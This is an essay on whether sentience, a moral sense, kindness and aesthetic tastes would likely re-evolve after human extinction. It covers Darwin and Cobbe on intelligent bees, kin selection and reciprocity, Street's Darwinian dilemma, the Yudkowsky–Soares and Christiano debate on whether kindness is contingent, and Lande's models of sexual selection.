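Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, thinks that intelligence could evolve again without sentience, because he sees sentience as a fairly contingent coincidence of human evolutionary history. He puts the odds that many, rather than few, technologically advanced alien species are sentient at one to two or one to three, and he gives a one-in-four chance that his reasoning contains a huge mistake.

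To show that intelligence can exist without experience, Soares imagines a time machine that performs a random series of actions, then resets time and tries another series if the result is not the one its builder specified. The machine could bring about very complicated results without planning, learning or feeling anything. It could even appear to defend itself, because any history in which something destroyed it too early would end in a reset. Soares concludes that a process can be extremely good at steering the world towards an outcome without being conscious.

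This shows that not every kind of powerful optimisation requires experience. But animals can't rerun time, and they have to find food with a small brain and little energy. Experience, or whatever mechanism produces it, might be one of the ways to do this that needs relatively little of either, in which case it could evolve often without being necessary.

His other argument applies more directly to animal experiments. Suppose that people always silently say "I sneezed" to themselves after sneezing, and that this remark is what matters morally. Dogs sneeze for the same ancestral reasons as people, but that doesn't show they make the remark. Similarly, an octopus could guard a wounded arm for the reasons a person does without having the further inner response that makes pain bad. Soares adds that people readily see minds even in stick figures, so their sympathy for an animal is unreliable evidence.

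Crook's results are harder to dismiss in this way than a sneeze is, because the octopuses' condition affected where they chose to go hours later. But an unconscious system could also learn to avoid a place, so Soares could accept all her measurements without changing his view. The main weakness in his case is that he does not explain the theory of consciousness behind his odds. Without it, nobody can check whether the part he thinks other animals lack is separate from their learning and perception or just something these involve.

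### Evidence that could decide between them

Researchers could make progress by comparing conscious and unconscious processing in humans. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they cannot see, so some visual behaviour does not require reported experience. If there are other tasks that people can do only when they are aware of a stimulus, experimenters could look for the same division in bees and octopuses. Finding it in all three lineages would support Powell's view, especially if the animals' brains produced it in different ways.

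Soares's view would gain support if human experience depended on a special mechanism, perhaps one for describing one's own mental states, that people could lose while still perceiving, learning and avoiding harm normally. It would also require that bees and octopuses lack both that mechanism and anything that does the same job. Checking for a substitute matters because, as Powell complains, scientists once denied consciousness to animals simply because they lacked a part of the human brain. Birds, for example, have no mammalian neocortex, but *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes column-like circuits and highly connected hubs in their forebrains. It adds that this anatomy does not establish that birds' feelings are equivalent to those of mammals.

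### Sentience in general and the life of an octopus

Even if Powell is right that minds recur, sentience could return without every form of experience returning. Sentience in general might not need to return. If insects, fish and octopuses all have it, some sentient animals would probably survive any disaster that spared a fair range of animal life. In the formula for expected loss, p would then be close to one.

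The value of p could be close to zero for the particular experience of an octopus. Octopuses evolved only once, and if they feel anything, their experience may depend on having arms that sense and act partly on their own. If they died out but squid survived, something similar might evolve again, as breeders might recreate the fantail from surviving pigeons. If every cephalopod died out, an intelligent descendant of crabs might feel pain and pleasure just as strongly, but its experience would probably be different in kind.

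How much that difference matters depends on s, the share of the lost worth that a replacement makes up. Someone who cares only about how pleasant or painful experiences are could count the crab's descendant as a full substitute, but someone who thinks an octopus's way of experiencing the world is good in itself could not, and would have a reason to protect octopuses even on a planet full of other happy animals. A replacement that serves the same function may not make up the lost worth. Powell points out that some social insects bury their dead, as Neanderthals did, and she suspects that both practices evolved because they limit disease. Ants could keep burying their dead after humans went extinct, but presumably without the grief and ceremony that make a human burial matter to the living.

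## Darwin's hive bees and the contingency of the moral sense

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and young, would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect was about as developed as the human one. He also considered what would happen if a social insect became intelligent enough to think about what it ought to do.

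He explained this in steps. Social instincts make an animal enjoy company, feel some sympathy for its companions and help them. As its mind develops, it keeps recalling its past actions. If it once snatched food from a companion, the hunger soon passed and is hard to remember vividly, but the social instinct that the hunger overrode is always present, so the animal looks back with dissatisfaction or even misery. Language then allows the group to agree on how each member should act, and habit strengthens obedience.

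But Darwin thought such an animal's sense of right and wrong might differ from ours, just as animals with a sense of beauty admire very different things. If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Worker bees do kill the males, or drones, and queens kill rival daughters. An intelligent worker who spared her brother in a moment of tenderness would later feel remorse. Darwin thus expected such animals to develop a conscience independently, but thought its contents would depend on the conditions in which they lived.

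Darwin's account explains why some impulses feel like duties, but it doesn't establish whether they are duties. By the same mechanism, a person with a lasting grudge might feel remorse for having briefly forgiven an enemy.

### Cobbe's objection

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish philosopher and at that time a friend of Darwin's, attacked the passage within months in her essay "Darwinism in Morals". She accepted that duties change with circumstances. In a world where nobody needed food, there would be no duty to feed the hungry, and among immortals there could be no murder. She compared ethics to geometry. We know from geometry that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but we have to measure a particular field to find out whether it is such a triangle. In the same way, she thought, people know by intuition that they should love their neighbours, and learn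 from experience what their neighbours need.

Cobbe thought the bees were a different case, because no version of benevolence could include workers killing drones. She concluded that Darwin thought different circumstances could have reversed moral principles themselves, as well as the acts that follow from them. Conscience would then have no independent standard to track, and would be equally trustworthy whichever principles it supported.

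Cobbe also claimed that no people had ever come to regard killing infants or the old as a sacred duty, although she believed some had done it for thousands of years because it was useful. She relied on contemptuous hearsay about distant peoples, and she set aside duties that rest on a religious command. Even if she was right about the facts, agreement among human peoples is poor evidence about the moral sense of an intelligent bee.

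In *From Emma Darwin to F. P. Cobbe*, a letter his wife wrote in April 1871, Darwin answered that the intelligent bees would still follow the principle of acting for the good of others in their community. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, reviewing the dispute in 1872, was sure that a superior bee would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted this in a note to his second edition, because many human societies had killed baby girls to limit theirs.

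In his reply to Cobbe, Darwin keeps a principle common to bees and people only by describing it loosely. Both would serve their communities, but for bees this would include killing their brothers. As with Lenski's bacteria, the outcome looks more repeatable when described in less detail. Cobbe could also say that if serving the community can require murder, it is not the same as doing right.

In 1881 the science writer Arabella Buckley described a difference that Darwin's reply had obscured. She wrote that ants are devoted to the community much more than to each other, whereas vertebrates first feel sympathy for particular individuals and then extend it to the group. If she was right, an intelligent descendant of wolves might object to the hive's code for roughly the same reasons people do.

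### Kin selection and reciprocity

Darwin thought sympathy had spread because communities with many sympathetic members flourished and raised the most offspring. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave a more exact explanation for help between relatives, known as kin selection. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread even if the helper has fewer offspring, because the relatives may carry copies of the same gene. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours helping when

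rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative inherited the same copy of a gene from a shared ancestor. In most animals r is 1/2 for a full sibling and 1/8 for a first cousin.

Suppose a bird gives up a nest in which she would have raised one chick and helps her sister raise three extra chicks. The benefit weighted by relatedness is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one chick she gave up, so selection favours helping. If she helps a cousin instead, the weighted benefit is only 1/8 × 3 = 3/8, and selection favours raising her own chick. The cousin would have to raise more than eight extra chicks for selection to favour helping.

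The same rule helps to explain why worker bees kill their brothers. Drones hatch from unfertilised eggs, so a worker and her brother share genes only through the queen, and r is 1/4. By autumn a drone has almost no chance of mating, so b is close to zero, but the honey he eats could help the colony survive the winter and raise more of the worker's relatives in spring. The cost of feeding him therefore exceeds the benefit.

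An animal does not need to calculate relatedness, or even recognise its relatives, for this to work. Many birds feed whatever chick is in their nest, which is why cuckoos can get other species to raise their young. Such rules of thumb can extend care beyond the family.

Reciprocity can explain help between animals that are not related. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that selection can favour helping a stranger who is likely to return the favour. Suppose two animals meet repeatedly, helping costs c and gives the other b, and after each meeting there is a chance w that they will meet again. Two animals that help each other every time each gain (b − c)/(1 − w) on average. A cheat who never helps gains b from a partner of this kind once, and nothing afterwards, because the partner stops helping. Cooperation therefore beats cheating when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to

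wb > c

If help benefits the recipient three times as much as it harms the helper, partners need more than a one-in-three chance of meeting again for reciprocity to be stable. Even then, reciprocity may not evolve. A lone cooperator among cheats is worse off for helping at the first meeting and gets nothing back, so a population of cheats can also be stable.

These two mechanisms suggest which parts of morality many social species might share. Care for the young and loyalty to relatives need only a way of directing help towards kin. Gratitude, trust and resentment of cheats are useful to animals that can recognise individuals and remember how each one behaved. An intelligent wolf or crow might therefore share more duties with humans than an intelligent ant would, since the ant's ancestors mostly treated nestmates as interchangeable.

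Neither mechanism favours helping an unrelated stranger whom the helper will never meet again, because r and w are both about zero. Darwin likewise thought that animals feel sympathy only for members of their own community. Concern for all people, or for other species, needs another explanation, such as overly broad rules of thumb or, in some human societies, religious teaching.

### Street's dilemma

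Cobbe feared that an evolved conscience could not be a guide to a moral law that holds for everyone. Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses evolution to argue that there is no such law. Her target is realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good, right or worth doing do not depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes, even the ones they would have after reflection. (Evaluative attitudes include desires and feelings of approval as well as considered judgements.)

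Street begins from the premise that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Across cultures, people tend to think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should repay kindness, and that someone who harms them deliberately deserves to be shunned or punished. They could in principle have held opposite values, such as that a person's kindness is a reason to hurt that person, but creatures with such values would have left few descendants. She adds that chimpanzees also seem to feel that help from another chimpanzee calls for help in return.

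Street thinks natural selection influenced human values indirectly. Early humans probably inherited simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, as a bird may feel drawn to feed its young, rather than full beliefs, such as that people should help those who help them. People later became able to reflect on their impulses and reject some of them, but Street thinks different tendencies would still have led to different considered values. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers soon mate with them. If humans had evolved like lions, she expects that men would often have felt that such killings were called for and that women would not have held it against them. Her other examples are bonobos, which have sex with many partners in all kinds of circumstances, and social insects. If humans had evolved like social insects, they would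 care about their own survival only as far as it helped the community.

A realist who accepts this premise has to decide how natural selection is related to the independent truths about value. Street argues that if there is no relation, people are like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides decide their course. The sailors could arrive by luck, but they would be far more likely to end up somewhere else. Most of people's beliefs about value would likewise probably be false, which she finds too far-fetched to accept.

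The other option is that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the truth about value. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that must compete with others. Her rival hypothesis is that value judgements spread because they linked circumstances to useful responses. A reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and the feeling that one ought to return a favour leads people to help those who have helped them. Both would have helped people to reproduce whether or not there were independent truths about value. She thinks her hypothesis is simpler and clearer, and better explains why people make these judgements rather than others.

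Street concludes that realism is false and prefers antirealism, the view that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things. In one version, something is a reason for a person if they would still consider it one after testing all their values against each other and against the facts. An antirealist does not have to explain why selection happened to lead people to the truth about value, because that truth depends on attitudes that selection shaped.

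She admits that the evolutionary story is speculative in its details and makes her argument conditional on its being roughly right. The general claim about kin and reciprocity seems fairly safe. It is less clear how far selection explains values that lead people to have fewer descendants, such as celibacy or giving most of one's income to strangers.

### The realist replies

A realist can accept that evolution distorted people's values and answer that reason has since corrected the distortion. Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value, but she argues that people can only ever test some of their value judgements against others. If most of these judgements were wrong from the start, the ones used for testing would be as unreliable as the ones being tested.

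Her answer is persuasive if the errors run through everything people value. But if selection left people right about a few important things, such as the badness of agony, they could use those to correct the rest. Astronomers similarly used poor instruments to make better ones, but they could check their predictions against the sky, and it is not obvious what people could check their values against.

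Other realists look for a third factor, a link between survival and value that would let selection lead creatures to the truth without their perceiving it. David Enoch proposes that survival is usually good. Selection makes creatures value whatever helps them to survive, so if survival is good, many of their judgements will be true. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues instead that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, and the other side if this claim is false. If it is true, selection has led creatures in roughly the right direction by making them seek pleasure and avoid pain. If even this claim is false, it is no longer far-fetched to think that most human value judgements are mistaken.

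The argument about contaminated tools also counts against these proposals. A realist's main evidence that survival is good is that it seems good to creatures that selection shaped to think so. An intelligent lion could argue in the same way that killing a rival's cubs is good, and that lions were lucky that selection led them to value what is truly good. The realist can reply that nobody can justify trusting their eyesight without at some point relying on what they see. This is a reasonable defence of continuing to believe that pain is bad, but the lion can use it too.

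In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to the tracking account are flawed. The account is most plausible if moral facts are a kind of natural fact, such as facts about what allows a group to cooperate, because ancestors who noticed such facts could well have left more descendants. But a realist who takes this view has to say whether it is right for bees to kill drones, since doing so helps the hive.

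Some realists also reject Street's definition of their view. They hold that pain is bad because the sufferer dislikes how it feels, whatever anyone judges about it. Street counts this dislike as an evaluative attitude, so by her definition they are not realists about pain. If they are right about pain, this kind of badness returns wherever creatures can suffer again.

### What each view implies for recovery

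If moral truths are independent of everyone's attitudes and can be discovered through careful reasoning, intelligent bees could rediscover them after the end of humanity, just as they could rediscover geometry. In the formula for expected loss, p for this knowledge would be close to the chance that reflective minds evolve again and have enough time to think. But the bees might learn that friendship is good without being able to feel it, in which case friendship itself would still be missing.

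According to a more sceptical form of realism, moral truths exist but evolved creatures have no reliable way to discover them. A new species would then be as badly placed as humans to find them. Human extinction would destroy less moral knowledge, because humans would have little of it.

If truths about value depend on valuers, intelligent bees would have no human moral truths to rediscover. They would have values of their own, and might regard mercy towards drones as a weakness. They could still be wrong about what their own values imply, but they would not be wrong simply because humans disagreed. The share of lost worth that a replacement makes up for, s, would then depend on who is judging, and no independent fact would settle disagreements about it. A human might think the hive's way of life made up for a tenth of what was lost with humanity, while a bee might think it made up for all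 of it.

Human extinction would not necessarily make everything people value worthless. People alive today can value the octopuses that will outlive them, and can judge by their own standards that a world with those octopuses is better than an empty one. Goods that partly consist of valuing would be lost more directly. Friendship, for example, requires two beings who care about each other, so it could not exist if nothing capable of such care were left.

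Realists can also accept this point about friendship, so the premise that some kinds of value depend on particular valuers does not require Street's antirealism. Her view adds the possibility that no later species would have any reason, by its own standards, to regret the loss or try to repair it.

### Empathy as a shortcut

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that kindness depended on how primate brains happened to develop. Early humans and their ancestors needed to predict the behaviour of allies and rivals. Brains are complicated, but each individual already had one that resembled everyone else's and could use it as a model, by imagining itself in another's place and seeing what it would think or want.

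This imagining was not fully separate from the individual's own feelings. Someone who sees a rock fall on another person's toe may wince, because predicting that person's pain involves feeling a little of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that natural selection then extended the same machinery to modelling oneself. They also think that friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into a general goodwill because human ancestors needed to cooperate before they were intelligent enough to work out explicitly whom they would benefit from helping.

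Other intelligent species might not have taken this route. If Anyone Builds It describes aliens that were already good at mathematics when they began to live in larger groups. Evolution gives them exact kinship instincts, so that they respond differently to an individual who shares 50% of their ancestry and one who shares 12.5%, the figures for siblings and cousins in Hamilton's rule. The aliens would form alliances based only on shared genes or explicit agreement, and would never develop a feeling of kinship that could extend to anyone, related or not. Another possible species resembles ants, with workers so closely related to their queen that they don't need general friendship or reciprocity.

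Yudkowsky and Soares say they would be saddened but not shocked if only about 1% of alien species cared about outsiders such as humans. They expect such concern to be much rarer in AI, which does not start with a humanlike brain to use as a model of people. They present the story about primates as a simplified guess and acknowledge that its roots may be much older.

There is good reason to think they are older. Members of almost any evolved species have brains like one another's, so wolves, crows and sociable aliens could use the same shortcut. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin repeats a traveller's report of a blind old pelican in Utah that was very fat, and must have been fed by its companions for a long time. Another observer told him of Indian crows feeding two or three blind companions. Darwin thought such cases were too rare for selection to have produced a special instinct for them.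 These reports are only anecdotes, but if they are accurate, something like sympathy exists far outside the primates.

The shortcut also explains discomfort at another's pain better than it explains kindness. Darwin discussed a similar theory from Adam Smith and Alexander Bain, in which the sight of another's suffering revives memories of one's own, and people help to relieve that discomfort. He objected that people feel far more sympathy for someone they love than for someone they do not care about, although both would revive the same memories. The ability to imagine pain does not determine whom a creature will want to help, or whether it will want to help at all, since a torturer could use it as well as a nurse. In a later essay, Cobbe described heteropathy, an emotion she thought was older than sympathy, in which one feels pleasure at another's pain and displeasure at another's pleasure.

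The mathematical aliens may be less likely than they seem. To apply Hamilton's rule exactly, an animal has to know who its relatives are, which is difficult where paternity is uncertain. It also has to estimate how its help will affect its own future reproduction and its relative's. A rule such as "help those you grew up with" needs much less information. Exact calculators might also have trouble finding allies, because they would leave a partner as soon as leaving was to their advantage. If individuals can choose their partners, selection may favour those whose loyalty does not depend on such calculations. This would not be enough to produce universal kindness, since a loyal friend can be indifferent to strangers.

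### How unusual were the human conditions?

Soares had argued in an earlier online exchange that intelligence does not automatically bring an inclusive concern for others. He would like alien creatures to have lives they enjoy, however strange those lives might be. But he regards this as a human value that other minds need not share, so a person might care about the welfare of an ant queen that does not care about theirs.

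The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to this argument and to a related one in which Yudkowsky lists the accidents that made humans kind. These include the need to trade favours, the inability to track favours and kinship explicitly, the use of empathy to understand others, and certain religious beliefs. Christiano counts about ten and objects that Yudkowsky gives no reason to think they were unusually favourable to kindness. Another species would have had different accidents, some of which might also have made it kind. Nobody chose humans as the example on the grounds that they were kinder than other intelligent species.

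He also thinks a longer list of factors should make humans look less exceptional. If many factors each contribute a little to kindness, their effects tend to average out, and most species end up near the middle. This depends on how the factors combine. Suppose there are ten independent factors, each with an even chance of being present in a given species. If kindness needs all ten, about one species in 1,000 will have it. If any seven are enough, about 17% will, and if any five are enough, about 62% will. Neither side has shown which of these cases is closest to the truth, and the real factors may not be independent.

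Christiano grants that arguments like Yudkowsky's might lower the chance that AI systems are kind to about 50% or somewhat less, but he finds a figure near zero absurd. To check his understanding, Soares paraphrased the reasoning in more general terms. Humans are the only minds observed so far, and they care a little about what other creatures want, so one might start with about a 50% chance that this would happen again. On this reasoning, the details of human history might reduce the chance to 10%, but not to 0.1%. A single case is weak evidence for starting at 50%, but it does make very confident predictions of unkindness hard to justify.

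Part of the disagreement is about what counts as kindness. Christiano means caring at least slightly about what weaker beings want, enough to spend perhaps a millionth of one's resources on it. Soares answers that there are very many ways to care about this, most of which would turn out badly. A powerful species might grant people's wishes before they were wise enough to choose well, or reshape the people into something it liked better. He suspects that humans who met a young alien species would be tempted to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. Christiano thinks an ordinary helper would ask the aliens and stop if they objected.

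Human behaviour gives some support both to Christiano and to Yudkowsky and Soares. People set aside nature reserves and pass laws against cruelty, often for animals that can do nothing for them in return. But they also spend far more on eating animals than on protecting them. If humans are typical of kind species, another such species might well care about the weak and still sacrifice them whenever protecting them conflicted with something it valued more. That species would satisfy Christiano's definition without restoring the universal concern that Yudkowsky and Soares fear is rare.

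Whether kind values could be recovered on Earth depends more on which animals survive than on what proportion of aliens are kind. If humans died out but other social mammals and birds survived, some of their descendants would start with parental care and attachments to particular companions. If only social insects survived, a new intelligent species would be more likely to start with loyalty to the hive. Sympathy between companions is therefore more likely to return in the first case. Nobody can say how much more would have to happen before either species cared about a stranger's child, because humans are the only example and biologists don't know which parts of human history were necessary.

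## The peacock's tail and tastes that depend on history

Darwin imagined a bee with a conscience of its own, and compared that conscience to the sense of beauty, which also differs between animals. Beauty is easier to study than conscience because biologists have a mathematical model of how a taste can depend on history.

Darwin explained ornaments such as the peacock's tail by sexual selection, which results from differences in mating success. A long tail makes a male easier to catch, but he can still leave more offspring than his rivals if females prefer long tails. This doesn't explain why peahens have that taste.

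### Fisher's runaway process

The geneticist Ronald Fisher proposed an explanation in 1915 and developed it in 1930. Suppose that slightly longer tails at first helped males to survive, so that females with a taste for them had healthier sons. A female with a strong taste for long tails tends to mate with a long-tailed male. Their sons inherit his tail and their daughters inherit her taste, but offspring of both sexes carry genes for both. Genes for the tail and genes for the taste therefore occur together more often than they would by chance, even if they lie on different chromosomes. Biologists call this a genetic correlation.

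From then on, the taste can spread without helping anyone survive. When females prefer long-tailed males, those males have more offspring, and genes for the taste spread along with genes for the tail. A stronger taste gives long tails a bigger advantage, which strengthens the taste further. Fisher thought this runaway process could make the taste and the tail evolve ever faster, well past the point where longer tails were good for survival.

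### A line of possible tastes

Fisher gave his argument in words. Mead and Arnold (2004), in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*, credit Russell Lande with the first mathematical model that confirmed it. Lande (1981), in *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits*, assumed that many genes affect the male trait and many affect the female preference. In 1982 Mark Kirkpatrick analysed a simpler version with one gene for each. His version is easier to solve completely, but two-gene models cannot produce an accelerating runaway. In both Lande's and Kirkpatrick's models, males contribute nothing except genes, and a female's preference does not affect how many young she has.

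Two forces act on the males' tails in Lande's model. Natural selection pulls the average towards the length that is best for survival, and female choice pulls it towards the length that females like best. Their combined strength, β, is

β = (ȳ − z̄)/ν² + (θ − z̄)/ω²

Here z̄ is the average tail length, ȳ is the average length that females most prefer, and θ is the length best for survival. The width ν describes how far a male can differ from a female's ideal before she loses interest, and ω describes how far his tail can differ from θ before his survival suffers much. Tails stop evolving when the two forces cancel. Setting β to zero gives

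ȳ = (1 + α)z̄ − αθ, where α = ν²/ω²

This is the equation of a straight line, and every point on it is an equilibrium. For any average tail length, however bad for survival, there is a female preference that would hold it in place. Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, found that the line stays exactly where it was even if females also grow a version of the ornament and natural selection acts on it.

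Where a population reaches the line depends on its genes. In each generation the average tail changes by Gβ/2 and the average preference by Bβ/2, where G is the genetic variance in tail length and B is the genetic covariance between tail and preference. The population therefore moves along a straight path with slope B/G. It reaches the line and stops there if this slope is less than 1 + α, but moves away from the line in a runaway if the slope is greater.

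### Two islands with different tastes

*Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection* (Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues, 2009) provides values for a worked example. If tail length is measured in standard deviations from the length best for survival, θ = 0. With ω² = 50 and ν² = 5, α is 0.1 and the line is ȳ = 1.1z̄. With G = 0.6 and B = 0.42, every population moves along a path with slope 0.7.

Two hypothetical islands have the same food and predators, and the average tail starts at 0 on both. The females who happened to colonise the first island prefer tails of +2, and those on the second prefer −2. The first population follows the path ȳ = 2 + 0.7z̄ until it meets the line ȳ = 1.1z̄, where males have an average tail of 5 and females prefer 5.5. By the same calculation, the second population ends with an average tail of −5 and a preference for −5.5. Each population covers half the distance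 to the line in about 29 generations.

On either island, a male with the average tail is only about 78% as likely to survive as one with the best tail. The environment doesn't favour one taste over the other, and if the two groups of colonists had landed on each other's islands, each island would have ended up with the other's taste.

If the females varied more in the genes for their taste, so that B/G was 1.4, neither population would reach the line. Tails on the two islands would diverge faster and faster until something outside the model stopped them, such as males becoming too encumbered to survive.

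The islands match the version of Gould's experiment in which a detail differs at the start. Uyeda and colleagues simulated the version in which only chance differs, using 10,000 pairs of populations that began at the same point on the line. Selection returns a population to the line if it strays but does not hold it at any one point there, so random changes in gene frequency can carry it a long way along the line. With an effective size of 1,000 breeding animals, 9% of pairs had diverged so far after 2,000 generations that females were less than a fifth as likely to accept a male from the other population as one of their own. After 10,000 generations the figure was about 45%, but only about 10% in populations of 5,000, because chance matters less in large populations. Some pairs drifted apart and later came to share a taste again.

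### Prum's view that beauty happens

Richard Prum, an ornithologist at Yale, thinks much of the beauty of animals arose this way. A University of Michigan account of one of his lectures sums up his view as "Beauty happens" and describes how he defends Darwin's belief that animals have an aesthetic faculty. On this view, a male's ornament need not indicate anything about his health. Females may still care intensely about such beauty, but Prum calls it arbitrary, meaning that a different taste could have been just as stable.

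Prum also wants biologists to treat the Lande-Kirkpatrick model as the null hypothesis, the explanation they accept until evidence rules it out. In *A new review (and critique) of Richard Prum's book on sexual selection* (2018), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne judged that the problems in Prum's 2017 book outweigh its good parts. One difficulty with the null hypothesis is that biologists may fail to find a link between tails and health only because they haven't looked hard enough. The model also relies on assumptions, above all that a female's preference doesn't reduce her survival or fertility. When Mead and Arnold reviewed the field in 2004, they knew of no data on how strongly selection acts directly on preferences.

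### Signals of quality and older senses

Zaidel (2019), in *The Evolution of Aesthetics and Beauty*, traces the main rival view to Alfred Russel Wallace, who held that females judge the health and strength of males. In the 1970s Amotz Zahavi added that an ornament that burdens a male can be a reliable signal, because a weak male could not bear the burden. If this is right, tastes are less contingent than Prum thinks. Females in many species would come to like whatever reveals a male's health, although a bright beak might reveal it as well as a long tail.

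Mead and Arnold object to treating this as an alternative to Fisher's process, because any inherited preference for an inherited ornament will tend to produce the genetic correlation that Fisher described. They also report an argument that the benefit of good genes is probably small. The preference has to be correlated with the ornament, and the ornament with the male's overall fitness. If each correlation is 0.3, the preference's correlation with fitness is only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They add that the question is far from settled.

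Another possibility is sensory bias, in which the preference is older than the ornament. A fish whose ancestors ate orange fruit might be drawn to orange before any male had orange spots. The taste would also depend on history, but on the much older history of the animal's senses, which many related species share.

Something like this is needed to explain a pattern that Fisher's process alone does not predict. On the line of equilibria, ornaments smaller than the survival optimum are as likely as larger ones, as on the second island. *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection* (Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski, 2013) surveyed experiments on mate choice and found 40 species with preferences about the size of a body part, including 34 in which females clearly preferred the exaggerated form. If both directions were equally likely, a result this lopsided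 would occur by chance only about four times in a million. Related species are not independent cases, and biologists may overlook small ornaments, but the paper considers it unlikely that enough examples are missing to restore the balance. Its model suggests that differences in harm to fitness cannot fully explain the pattern, and it proposes that larger ornaments are easier to perceive. A taste for conspicuous things may therefore recur reliably even if a taste for the peacock's eyespots does not.

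### How costs shrink the line to a point

A female searching for a rare kind of male may lose time or meet a predator. On the line of equilibria, tails have stopped changing, so they no longer change the preference. Nothing then opposes even a slight disadvantage from being choosy, and the population moves along the line to the preference with the least disadvantage, which is the only equilibrium left. Both islands would end with the same taste, and if that taste was for the tail best for survival, males on neither island would keep an ornament.

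Many biologists took this as a serious objection to Fisher's process. But the collapse is complete only in an infinitely large population. Uyeda and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 in which preferences reduced fitness by various amounts, and found that chance scattered the populations around the point in a long, thin cloud. When the reduction was very small, the average ornaments of two populations could still differ by nearly six standard deviations. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* adds that runaways occur in a wide range of models where preferences reduce fitness. If this is right, tastes should be most contingent when they reduce their owners' fitness least.

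### Do people like the calls that animals like?

If tastes were entirely arbitrary, people would have no reason to prefer the same frog calls that frogs do. James, Woolley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*, using 110 pairs of sounds from 16 species of insects, frogs, birds and mammals. Earlier experiments had established which sound in each pair the animals preferred. Female túngara frogs, for example, choose a call with an added "chuck" over a plain one about 84% of the time. The researchers played the pairs online to 4,196 people, who chose the sound they liked more.

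People agreed with the animals 54.0% of the time over all pairs, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Agreement rose to 56.4% when the animals preferred one sound by at least two to one, and to 59.5% when the preference was at least three to one. People also answered 51 milliseconds faster, on average, when they chose the animals' favourite.

These percentages look small partly because people are inconsistent. People who heard the same pair twice made the same choice only 63% of the time. If such lapses are random and equally common for all pairs, someone with exactly the animals' taste would agree with them only about three-quarters of the time. But the evidence is weaker than one might expect from 48,567 answers, because it comes from only 16 species.

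People and animals agreed most about adornments such as trills and chucks, about lower-pitched frog calls, and about crickets' ancestral chirps, which people and crickets both preferred to a recently evolved purr. They disagreed about zebra finches, because females prefer males who learned their song from a tutor, while people preferred the songs of males who grew up without one. No single feature of the sounds predicted both people's and animals' choices across all the pairs, so people may sometimes like the same call as animals do, but for a different reason.

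Michael Ryan, one of the researchers, attributes the agreement to sensory features that people share with other animals, according to UT Austin's *Which Mating Call to Choose?*. This fits sensory bias better than purely arbitrary runaway selection. But shared senses would not explain why finches care about tutoring, which people apparently do not hear as an improvement.

Experiments with music suggest that the overlap is limited. In *Is consonance attractive to budgerigars?*, the birds spent no more time near consonant sounds than near dissonant ones, and when the researchers built both from budgerigar calls, the birds preferred silence. A preference for consonance may not be universal among humans either, since only women stayed longer near consonant sounds in a similar test. *Female Budgerigars Attend Equally to Rhythmic Beat or Repetition* also reports a difference between the species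 in rhythm, with people favouring a beat and repetition together.

### Human music and art

Zaidel describes how Zahavi and later the psychologist Geoffrey Miller extended theories of mate choice to human art. If singing and carving first attracted partners by displaying skill, other clever animals that choose their mates might also develop arts. *Darwin Versus Wallace* instead applies the Lande-Kirkpatrick model to human mate preferences, which would give chance a larger part in shaping them. The model fits humans imperfectly because many fathers help raise their children, so a woman's choice of partner can affect how many of her children survive, which Lande's model assumes cannot happen.

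People also learn much of their taste. Children who grow up with certain songs learn both the songs and a liking for them, so a musical tradition and the taste for it can spread together without any genetic correlation. The musical tastes of two isolated villages could drift apart as the simulated populations did, and probably much faster. Liking one scale rather than another does people almost no harm, so little would bring the villages back to the same point. Unlike the islands, the villages could borrow each other's music once they met.

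If humans died out, the chance of music returning would depend on how much of it had to come back. Attraction to elaborate sound would hardly need to re-evolve, because birds, frogs and insects already have it, and some of them may even enjoy it. *Do Cockatiels Choose Their Favourite Tunes?* cites evidence that in white-throated sparrows the song of their own species activates reward pathways much as music does in people. Symphonies would be harder to recover because they also need cumulative culture. A recording could survive, but a new species might hear it as people hear the finches' songs, and prefer the version that its makers thought worse.

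### A contingent taste and the worth of what it made

None of this shows that the peacock's tail is worth less because peahens could have liked something else. The history explains why this ornament exists instead of another. A marriage is no worse because the couple met when one of them missed a train. Convergence between species doesn't make what they like more valuable either. If people and frogs both like chucks because their ears work alike, the shared taste reflects how they hear, and a sound that only zebra finches appreciate might still be better.

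The contingency does affect how bad a loss would be, which depends, as with the octopus, on what has worth. Either taste can fully replace the other if only the females' pleasure counts and females on the two islands enjoy their males equally, but not if the long tail has some worth of its own. On Street's view, the females of the two islands could disagree about this without either group being mistaken.

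The males' lives also matter. An average male on either island loses about 22% of his chance of survival because of his ornament, so someone who cares mainly about welfare might prefer that neither taste had evolved.

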